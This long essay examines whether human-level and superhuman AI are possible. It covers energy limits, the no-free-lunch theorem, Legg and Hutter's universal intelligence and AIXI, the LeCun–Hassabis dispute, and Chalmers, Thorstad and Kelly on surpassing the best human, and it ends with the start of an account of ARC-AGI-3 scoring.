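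### Forbidden, or only expensive?

No known law of physics forbids human-level intelligence in silicon. The human brain achieves it on 20 watts, and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is easily low enough for a machine to do the same. Distance isn't a decisive obstacle either. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and light in optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal could cross a network 300 kilometres wide in the time a nerve signal takes to cross a head.

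Physics rules out some ways of building a generally intelligent computer. Landgrebe and Smith count about 10^26 interacting particles in a brain. A computer that updated each of them every femtosecond, a usual step length in molecular simulations, would perform at least 10^41 operations a second. At Landauer's limit, that would take around 3 × 10^21 watts, nearly 20,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If intelligence depended on that much detail, simulating it digitally with ordinary irreversible operations would be hopeless, but there is little reason to think it does.

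The electricity is affordable at the estimates in the first table. If power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips use only 5% of their capacity, a machine that needs 10^15 FLOP a second would cost about 20 cents an hour to power, and one that needs 10^17 about $20. One that needs 10^21 would cost $200,000 an hour, too much for almost every job. Even so, 1.4 million H100s could in theory do about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, so a site such as Colossus 2 might run the equivalent of one very slow brain by Dettmers's old estimate.

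A machine also needs enough computing power to learn. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. At 20% utilisation, 1.4 million H100s could do that much computation in an hour, and developers can run such machines for months. If Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is about right, developers already have enough raw computing power but lack a program that learns as much from each operation as a child does.

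## Whether any intelligence can be fully general

A program that learned as well as a child might still not count as generally intelligent, because some researchers deny that even people are. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was until recently a leading AI researcher at Meta, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because he thinks even human intelligence is very specialised. He doesn't mean that machines can never match people. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence.

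Whether he is right depends on what "general" means. In the strongest sense, a theorem rules out general intelligence for both people and machines.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose three kinds of mushroom grow on an island, and each is either safe or poisonous. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities:

| Possibility | Red | Brown | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Poisonous |
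| 3 | Safe | Poisonous | Safe |
| 4 | Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| 5 | Poisonous | Safe | Safe |
| 6 | Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous |
| 7 | Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe |
| 8 | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |

You find out that the red and brown ones are safe, so only possibilities 1 and 2 remain. If you guess that the white one is safe too, you are right in possibility 1 and wrong in possibility 2. The opposite guess, which goes against the pattern, is right only in possibility 2. Any other result for the first two mushrooms also leaves two possibilities, one where the third is safe and one where it is poisonous. So every rule for guessing the third mushroom is right in half of the remaining possibilities.

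Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a general version:

*Take all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of labels Y, and count each function equally. Then every learning algorithm, whatever examples it has seen, gets the same average share of the unseen inputs wrong: (|Y| − 1)/|Y|.*

Here |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels the error is 50%, and with ten it is 90%, the same as for blind guessing. The proof works like the mushroom example. The functions that fit the training examples divide equally among the possible labels of any unseen input, so the examples carry no information about its label.

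The theorem is about all learners, including brains. It therefore can't show that people have an ability that computers lack.

The no-free-lunch theorem also has little bearing on a world with regularities, because it assumes that every function is equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) says this assumption amounts to an explicit statement that learning is impossible.

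Most of the functions in the average have no pattern. A yes-or-no function on n possible inputs can be written as a string of n bits, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound by which at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. The theorem therefore mostly covers tasks like predicting coin tosses, which nobody expects an intelligent being to do. Real mushrooms do follow a pattern, since related species tend to contain similar poisons.

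David Wolpert, who proved the best-known version, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world. That means it needs an inductive bias that suits the problems it will be used on. One candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simple functions are given more weight than complicated ones, some algorithm does better than chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

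Even a learner with a good bias needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four bits from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If the learner sees a random selection instead, it will probably find the right rule.

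The theorem does establish that no learner can succeed without assumptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects the assumption learners need with what Hume called the uniformity of nature. People make that assumption all the time, so an AGI can make it too.

### Measuring intelligence across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used Occam's razor to define a kind of intelligence that isn't tied to human tasks. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

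Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols mean:

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, possibly at random.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a Turing machine can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
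- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, i.e. the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of the environments is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess, because it is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a learner will notice after a while and change its guess. To score highly, an agent must adapt like this in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

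The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter justify this preference for simplicity with a question from intelligence tests. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58. The test counts 10 as correct because it follows the simpler pattern.

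Deep Blue gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add less than 10^−300 to its total, and it can't play anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

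This seems right for Deep Blue, but by the same arithmetic, mastering any single complicated skill, such as becoming the world's best surgeon, would hardly change an agent's score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses, but they say this is hard to know without experiments.

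The score also depends on which universal Turing machine measures the complexity. Legg and Hutter say the choice matters little, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, and only a few if the machines are reasonable. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. If the machine had a one-bit instruction for chess, Deep Blue could earn at least half of the highest possible score by always winning. Nobody would choose that machine, but there is no agreed rule for choosing one, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial".

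### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers every computable environment and gives each one an initial probability based on 2^(−K(μ)).
2. It updates these probabilities in light of everything it has observed so far.
3. It works out the possible futures that could follow from each action, and how likely they are.
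4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If opening a new door might lead to much more reward later, doing so already has a high expected value.

No computer can run AIXI. To calculate K(μ), it would have to find the shortest program with a given output, which requires solving the halting problem to know which shorter programs never stop. Even if K were computable, there would be too many futures to consider. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are 10^40 possible futures when looking just 20 steps ahead.

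No computer program can predict as well as AIXI, even by a different method. AIXI's method makes only a finite number of mistakes on any sequence of zeros and ones that a program can produce. But for any program that predicts the next digit, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each prediction. The first program gets every digit of that sequence wrong, while AIXI makes only a finite number of mistakes on it.

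Even AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns you the note, until the thirteenth, when he shoots you for saying it. An intelligent player will have learned to say "yes" by then, while someone who has missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. In another game, he shoots players who say "no" to the thirteenth note instead. The two games are identical up to that point, so no agent can be sure of surviving both. If general intelligence meant getting the highest possible reward in every environment, it would be logically impossible.

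Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence as the theoretical scale for their report on superintelligence. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report, so the choice is not surprising. Human-level AGI is some way along the scale, ASI is well above it, and AIXI, which they call Universal AI, is the end point. More and more powerful ASIs could approach that end point but never reach it. Because the scale is continuous, the team doesn't think it needs an exact score at which AGI or ASI begins.

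It is sensible to use the universal intelligence measure as an idea rather than a test, because nobody can compute the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and tries to estimate it instead. Some algorithms also approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain.

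AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with a training method that starts from nothing. A large trained network may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but Genewein and colleagues say AIXI must win eventually as the tests become broader, if it has learned from the same data as the network.

AIXI also can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to fix this. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for useful AI in this one. That objection seems right to me for engineering, but it doesn't undermine the theory's main use, which is to show that human intelligence is nowhere near a mathematical ceiling.

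### Yampolskiy's argument that humans are not general

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doesn't think people qualify as AGI. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913, and when it fails, the company explains that most people can't do that either.

His argument is short:

1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
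2. Some agents can learn things that no human can learn.
3. So humans are not general.

For the second premise, he cites specialised programs that by 2020 could already estimate people's faces from recordings of their voices, work out passwords from the sound of typing, and predict age, sex and smoking habits from pictures of the retina. A later version of the paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that, just as dogs smell odours we can't, there are perhaps thoughts we can't think.

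It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn a task, so Yampolskiy suggests looking for tasks that would take a person more than 120 years to learn and a computer only seconds. He also cites LeCun's example of the optic nerves, each of which has about a million fibres. The brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun is sure that if a surgeon connected the fibres in a random order, even when the patient was an infant, the patient would never learn to see as well as other people.

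The example shows an inductive bias in human vision. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn equally well from the scrambled picture, because it assumes nothing about which points are neighbours. For the same reason, it usually needs more examples to learn from ordinary pictures. The bias limits human vision, but not necessarily human intelligence. Neighbouring points in a picture tend to have similar brightness, so a person with a computer could use recordings from the fibres to work out the original order.

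Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but the definition is too strict to be useful. No machine can memorise a string of digits too long to fit in its memory, so for every finite machine, a larger one could learn something it can't. Taken literally, the definition implies that no physical machine will ever be an AGI.

He also tries to get around the no-free-lunch theorem by letting an AI contain many algorithms and choose among them. This doesn't work, because a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm. On the mushroom island, it would still be right in half of the remaining possibilities. Wolpert likewise treats a scientist who follows a fixed procedure as a rule that turns data into guesses.

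Yampolskiy also argues that because AGI, as he defines it, can learn everything learnable, it is the same thing as superintelligence, so the step from one to the other must be immediate. But a definition can't establish how quickly anything will happen. If engineers build a machine that matches the median person and need another thirty years to build one that surpasses the best scientists, his definition only changes which of the two machines is called AGI.

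### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun also co-wrote a paper that proposes replacing AGI with a different goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people seem general only because they can't see what they are missing. Evolution made them good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, and poor at much else.

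Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but a modern computer can easily run a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. This wording is slightly odd, since we don't call a champion rower bad at rowing because motorboats are faster. But the example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, which makes it more plausible that machines could surpass people at other things.

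Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject the existing definitions of AGI on at least one of these grounds:

- Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they call something general that isn't.
- Definitions that cover all computable tasks are not feasible, because no machine has the resources to do well at all of them.
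- Definitions based on performing economically valuable work are impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The first complaint is that the word "general" is misleading. A definition such as "matches a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks" describes the same machine whether or not we call it general, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that some readers will consider the complaint merely semantic. They answer that a misleading name can lead a whole field to pursue the wrong goal.

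They cite the no-free-lunch theorem to support the second complaint. The theorem would refute a claim of success across all functions weighted equally, but Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who learns long multiplication can in principle multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and can hurt when they compete.

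Their alternative is **superhuman adaptable intelligence** (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. It does not have to be superhuman at everything from the start, or all at once. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But those could be two copies of the same system after different training, and the paper allows that a single system could do both well if it had specialised parts.

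SAI is a clearer target than many definitions of AGI because it specifies learning and not just performance. It is also more demanding than most. A machine that could learn every human job to the standard of an average worker would be an AGI by many definitions, but not an SAI.

The proposal's formal definition covers *any* task that humans can do, while the abstract mentions only *important* ones, and the proposal leaves open how to decide which tasks are important or useful. The proposed metric also needs a weight for each task. If one machine learns chess in an hour and laundry in a year, and another learns each in a month, we can't say which adapts faster until we decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter had to choose weights for the same reason.

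### LeCun against Hassabis

The paper followed a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. He said people "suck" at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through all the moves.

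Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he said a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

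Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is true, but it is also true of every machine. Hassabis's standard has the opposite weakness, because it is very easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory could run the same learning program as a data centre, only much more slowly. His claim also needs a small correction. The program that prints the opposite of every prediction shows that no single program can learn everything computable, however long it runs. For each computable sequence, some program can learn it given enough time and memory, but no fixed amount is enough for all sequences.

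Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger than his point about Turing machines. Calculus and aircraft design had no part in human evolution, yet people learned to do both. Rats and cats don't have this kind of generality, and LeCun's examples of human weakness don't show that people lack it.

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions:

| What "general" means | Are people general? | Could a machine be? |
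|---|---|---|
| Better than chance on average over all functions, counted equally | No | No, by the no-free-lunch theorem |
| The highest possible universal intelligence | No | No computer can reach it, though better programs can get closer |
| Able to learn anything that another agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | No | No finite machine, if taken literally |
| Able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data (Hassabis) | Roughly, with unlimited paper | Yes, if the budget can grow with the task |
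| Able to do most of the cognitive tasks that people do (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, as the standard comes from people | No known theorem forbids it |

LeCun also said on the podcast that people who expect AGI within a year or two are deluded, and that language models won't reach it because the real world is too complicated to turn into tokens. His prediction about this one method could be right or wrong regardless of whether human intelligence is as general as Hassabis says, or whether any intelligence is general.

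## Whether one system can surpass the best human at everything

A machine that could do most of what people do might still lose to the best people at nearly all of it. Chalmers doesn't think it would lose for long. He calls a machine "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and argues:

1. If there is human-level AI, its makers will have used an extendible method.
2. If they used an extendible method, they will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
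3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will arrive soon after human-level AI.

"Soon" means within decades. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children, the usual way to make an intelligent being, doesn't qualify, because getting better at conceiving them wouldn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation may not qualify either, since beyond a certain point greater accuracy only makes the emulation more like the person it copies. Engineers could still run the copy faster or alter it, and what they learned might lead them to an extendible method. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms look more promising, because people can improve almost every program they write.

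Step 3 has a gap. Chalmers says the step follows from the definition of "extendible", but his human-level AI only has to equal an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the cleverest. Improving an average mind once might produce one only slightly above average, so engineers may have to extend the method many times. A critic could also say human intelligence is already at or near a maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one. The chess programs that beat Magnus Carlsen support his reply, at least for one ability.

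### Advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that computers have over brains, all of which grow with more computing power. Some improve a system's best performance on a task, while others mainly let it do more work.

| Advantage | What it allows | Does it improve the best performance on a single task? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Yes, if there is a lot to read or a deadline |
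| Processing speed | More steps of reasoning, one after another or side by side | Often, with diminishing returns |
| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet, as models already do | Yes, where people forget or lose track |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running | Only if the better computer helps |
| Exact copying | Backups, and as many identical workers as the hardware can run | Not by itself |
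| Sharing experience | Many copies learning from what one copy did | Yes, if the lesson carries over |

The last row comes with a warning that watching others act is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. Brains may also have advantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and N. Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can only communicate slowly. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether training on human data is enough to solve this problem.

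These advantages make it very plausible that a machine as good as a person at research or accounting would soon be better. It is less obvious that they would help a machine tell jokes, because reading faster doesn't seem to be what makes the best comedians funny.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained improvement

Some writers expect AI to improve itself until it is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt this. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth can look like this for a while and then slow down. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued.

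The other four reasons explain why progress might slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.
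- Hardware improvements run into limits on energy and money, and into the size of atoms.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also disputes the assumption behind the explosion, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing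 computers.

I find these objections convincing against an explosion that continues over many generations of machines. They are much weaker against the claim that machines will pass the best human, and Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Suppose each generation's improvement is half the previous one's, so 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Even an endless series of generations would add only about 21% in total. That would not be an explosion, but a machine that started level with the best human would still end up ahead, though one that started level with an average human might not.

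Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. Linear gains are enough to overtake a champion who isn't improving, as long as someone keeps funding the growth in computing power.

### A higher total with one defeat

Chalmers's argument is about intelligence as a whole, but a hyperhuman system has to match or beat the best human at each ability separately. Chalmers accepts that how intelligence relates to particular abilities is an open question. Intelligence might correlate with skill at calculation but much less with wisdom, and abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines.

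Suppose we score a system from 0 to 100 on four abilities and compare it with the best person at each:

| Ability | System | Best person at this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 97 | 90 |
| Translating novels | 98 | 88 |
| Diagnosing illness | 96 | 89 |
| Stand-up comedy | 75 | 92 |
| Total | 366 | 359 |

The system has the higher total but loses badly at comedy, so it isn't hyperhuman on this list. It might well beat any one person's total by a wide margin, since the right-hand column probably contains the scores of four different people. The total also depends on the weights, and if comedy counts double, the people win by 451 to 441.

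Surpassing the best human at every ability is much harder when the list of abilities is long. If a system had a 99% chance of leading on each of 500 abilities, and these chances were independent, its chance of leading on all of them would be 0.7%. Real abilities aren't independent, because a better learning method usually helps with many at once. But anyone who expects a system to lead on all of them has to assume that these improvements extend to every ability, including the unusual ones.

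### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of a machine "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, though it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects machines to surpass people on many dimensions, but says that "no one entity will do all we do better".

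*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that for any formula that combines many abilities into one score, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

But a system can be better than another without a ladder, by being better on every dimension. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, gives the example of center field in baseball. The position takes running, throwing, hitting and judgment, yet every major league center fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger, because they are better at each part. In symbols, if the system's score aᵢ is at least as high as the human score hᵢ for every ability i, then

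Σ wᵢaᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢhᵢ

for any weights wᵢ that are zero or more. Nobody has to agree on the weights. If the system loses on even one ability, however, some choice of weights puts the humans ahead.

The baseball example compares professional center fielders with an ordinary person, so it proves less than it seems to. The best sprinters would outrun those center fielders, and the best pitchers would probably outthrow them. No athlete is the best in the world at every part of the game, partly because the ideal body for one part is wrong for another. One reader also commented that we know the component skills of a center fielder, and asked whether we understand intelligence equally well. So the reply shows that the idea of leading on every dimension makes sense, but gives no reason to expect a machine to do it.

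### Trade-offs and specialised tools

Kelly's second argument doesn't depend on the ladder. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none very well. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

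He may well be right that a general system will lose to specialised ones, but a hyperhuman system only has to beat people. A family car is slower than a racing car but still faster than any sprinter. The best humans would remain unsurpassed in some ability only if trade-offs eliminated a general machine's whole lead over people in that ability, which is more likely where the lead is small.

Designing a physical machine for one task can also make it unfit for another. A crane can't thread a needle, but one computer can store a chess program and a translation program without making either worse. A general system could use specialised programs or, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, train specialist copies of itself and run as many as it needs. It might sometimes choose the wrong specialist, and if it sent one chess position in twenty to the translator, it would lose many games. Its score on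 each ability would be roughly that of its best specialist, minus the losses from such mistakes.

Whether such a bundle counts as "one system" is a matter of definition. Genewein and colleagues count millions of instances as a single ASI. In a 2025 column in the Taipei Times, the journalist Gideon Lichfield suspects that specialised intelligences would be cheaper and more reliable than a general one for most needs. If so, companies might never build the general system, though they still could.

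Switching between modes is less helpful when the trade-off is between speed and accuracy. Suppose a system has a fast mode that answers medical questions in one second and gets 90% right, and a slow mode that takes a minute and gets 99% right. The best doctor takes five seconds and gets 95% right. The system can beat her on either speed or accuracy by choosing the right mode. But if a patient needs the best answer available within five seconds, the system can only use its fast mode, which is less accurate than the doctor.

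To beat her at every deadline, the system needs a mode for each one that is at least as accurate as she is. Faster hardware can help. If it were twelve times as fast, the slow mode would also take five seconds. People have less room for improvement here because they can't replace their brains with faster ones.

Switching can't protect a system from bad luck either. Someone who picks lottery numbers by birthday will occasionally beat any machine, even AIXI. So a sensible claim that a machine surpasses people has to be about average results over many attempts.

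### Where people already play perfectly

Two people who know how to play tic-tac-toe will always draw. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a wiki entry on levels of machine ability, perfect play in this game is not superhuman, because humans can learn it with a little practice. A machine can't do better than perfect play, so if "everything" includes tic-tac-toe, the claim has to be that a machine "matches or exceeds" the best human at everything, rather than "exceeds".

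Chance can also limit performance. Everyone correctly predicts half of fair coin tosses on average, and greater intelligence cannot improve on that.

Whether an ability has a ceiling often depends on how we score it. A careful person can match a computer's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers, but the computer is billions of times faster. Most abilities that people care about, such as research, teaching or running a company, seem to have a lot of room for improvement beyond the best human performance. Still, a machine can't exceed people at a children's game they already play perfectly, so it is more accurate to say "matches or exceeds" than "exceeds".

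Much more depends on how finely we divide abilities. Arbital describes machines that are far stronger than any human at a game but sometimes make moves that human masters can see are wrong. Such a machine beats everyone at Go but is still worse than human masters at finding a good move in some positions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be similarly strange, combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, and they say such errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. That seems right, but if "good moves in this kind of position" counts as a separate ability, the same error is enough to show that the system isn't hyperhuman.

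### Friends, witnesses and representatives

People value some roles because a human fills them. A machine might be kind, observant and good at drafting laws and still not be your friend, a witness in court or your member of parliament. If being a friend counts as an ability, machines may never match us at everything.

One way to tell whether a role depends on more than ability is to ask whether, of two people with the same abilities, one could fill it and the other couldn't. This is clearly possible for a witness. The most observant person in the world can't testify that she saw a crash if she was at home, but a careless man who was standing on the corner can. Remembering and describing the crash are abilities, and a camera may do both better than he can, but having been there, swearing an oath and facing prison for lying are facts about his situation.

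The same goes for elected representatives, since a candidate who loses by one vote is no less capable than before. Friendship depends partly on skills, such as listening well and remembering what matters to someone, and a machine might have more of them than most of us. But people also value that a particular person, with a life of their own, chose to spend the evening with them, so a friend's twin with the same skills wouldn't automatically be a friend too.

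These roles don't refute a claim about abilities, but they do leave a difficult group of tasks where the result depends on who performs them. For example, a patient might feel comforted by kind words until she learns that a computer wrote them. A machine might beat the best human at finding words that comfort her when the author is hidden, but it might never do so when she knows who the author is, however good its words are. I think it is more useful to leave out tasks where the performer's identity affects the result, because they measure people's attitudes to machines as well as skill. Someone who includes them should expect the hyperhuman claim to be false for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

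Genewein and colleagues mention that even if people could no longer add any useful thinking to a powerful ASI, they would still have to use it to produce things that humans find worthwhile. A machine can't like things on a person's behalf, even though it might predict what that person will like better than they can.

### Which humans, and with what tools?

The standard depends on which humans the machine is compared with and what tools they have. A machine might beat every individual at designing bridges but lose to a firm of two hundred engineers. It might beat the mathematicians of 2026 but lose to those of 2040, who would have better software. Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to 2010 technology for this reason, and Chalmers sets his baseline at current human standards. Chalmers also counts people with computer implants in their brains as artificial, so the first AI+ by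 his definition could be one of them.

The humans in the comparison should have the ordinary tools of their trade, as of a stated year. A surgeon needs a scalpel to operate, and a mathematician without paper is at a disadvantage unrelated to talent. It would also be unfair to let the machine call specialised programs while the humans work everything out by hand.

The people compared with the system can't have access to it, or they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. If they could copy it, the most the system could achieve is a result that people can't improve on. Arbital calls a system "efficient" when human advice adds nothing to its performance, and estimates that chess programs were around this level in 2016, when teams of a human and a computer were starting to lose to computers alone. People could still match the computer by copying all its moves, but that would show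 little human ability.

Beating the best individual is also a separate claim from beating a large organisation. A machine's owners can run as many copies of it as they can afford, so a fair contest against a team should allow multiple copies. The copies might do well, but their success would depend on how well they work together and on the size of the budget.

### The claim that survives

Even a fair contest needs a stated list of abilities, because logic alone prevents any machine from beating people at literally everything. For any machine, someone could write a sentence that people can truthfully assert and the machine can't, like the one for the computer M in the discussion of Gödel's theorem. Such a loss shouldn't matter to anyone, but it counts if the list includes everything.

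With these corrections, the strongest version of the claim that I can defend is:

*For a stated, finite list of abilities, one system, together with the programs it can call, could match or exceed the best individual human at each of them. The comparison uses average results over many attempts with the same time limits, and the human has the tools of a stated year but not the system itself.*

This version is only a claim about what is possible, so it needs surprisingly few assumptions. If some program could match the best human at each ability on the list, engineers could put all of these programs on one computer, along with another program that reliably chooses between them. Trade-offs between abilities would matter mainly in tasks that need several abilities at once, and those tasks can be added to the list as separate items. A critic therefore has to name an ability at which no program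 could ever match the best human. Neither Kelly nor Thorstad does this, and I don't know of a good candidate among most kinds of cognitive ability.

The claim that one system will surpass the best human at everything is much harder to defend as a prediction than as a possibility. Engineers would have to succeed at every ability on the list and consider each one worth the effort. The extension argument supports the prediction best for abilities such as mathematics, where more computing power helps and good work is easy to tell from bad. It offers much less support for comedy, where the same joke can succeed with one audience and fail with another. A hyperhuman system would have to surpass the best comedians too, so predicting when it will arrive means predicting when machines will master whichever ability takes them longest.

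## What measured performance shows so far

The hyperhuman claim is that a machine can outperform the best person at every ability on a list. Existing tests are easier. Some compare the machine with ordinary volunteers, and others only count its correct answers. Most also use only tasks whose results a computer can check. On such tests, machines improved extremely fast in 2026.

### Learning a game without instructions

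ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that test how quickly a player learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so book knowledge should be little help.

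The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only the games in which at least two of the ten finished every level. So when the Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical volunteer could solve them all.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A machine's score for the level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the machine needs. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit. A machine that needs twice the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 1/3.

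| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official leaderboard | 0.50% |
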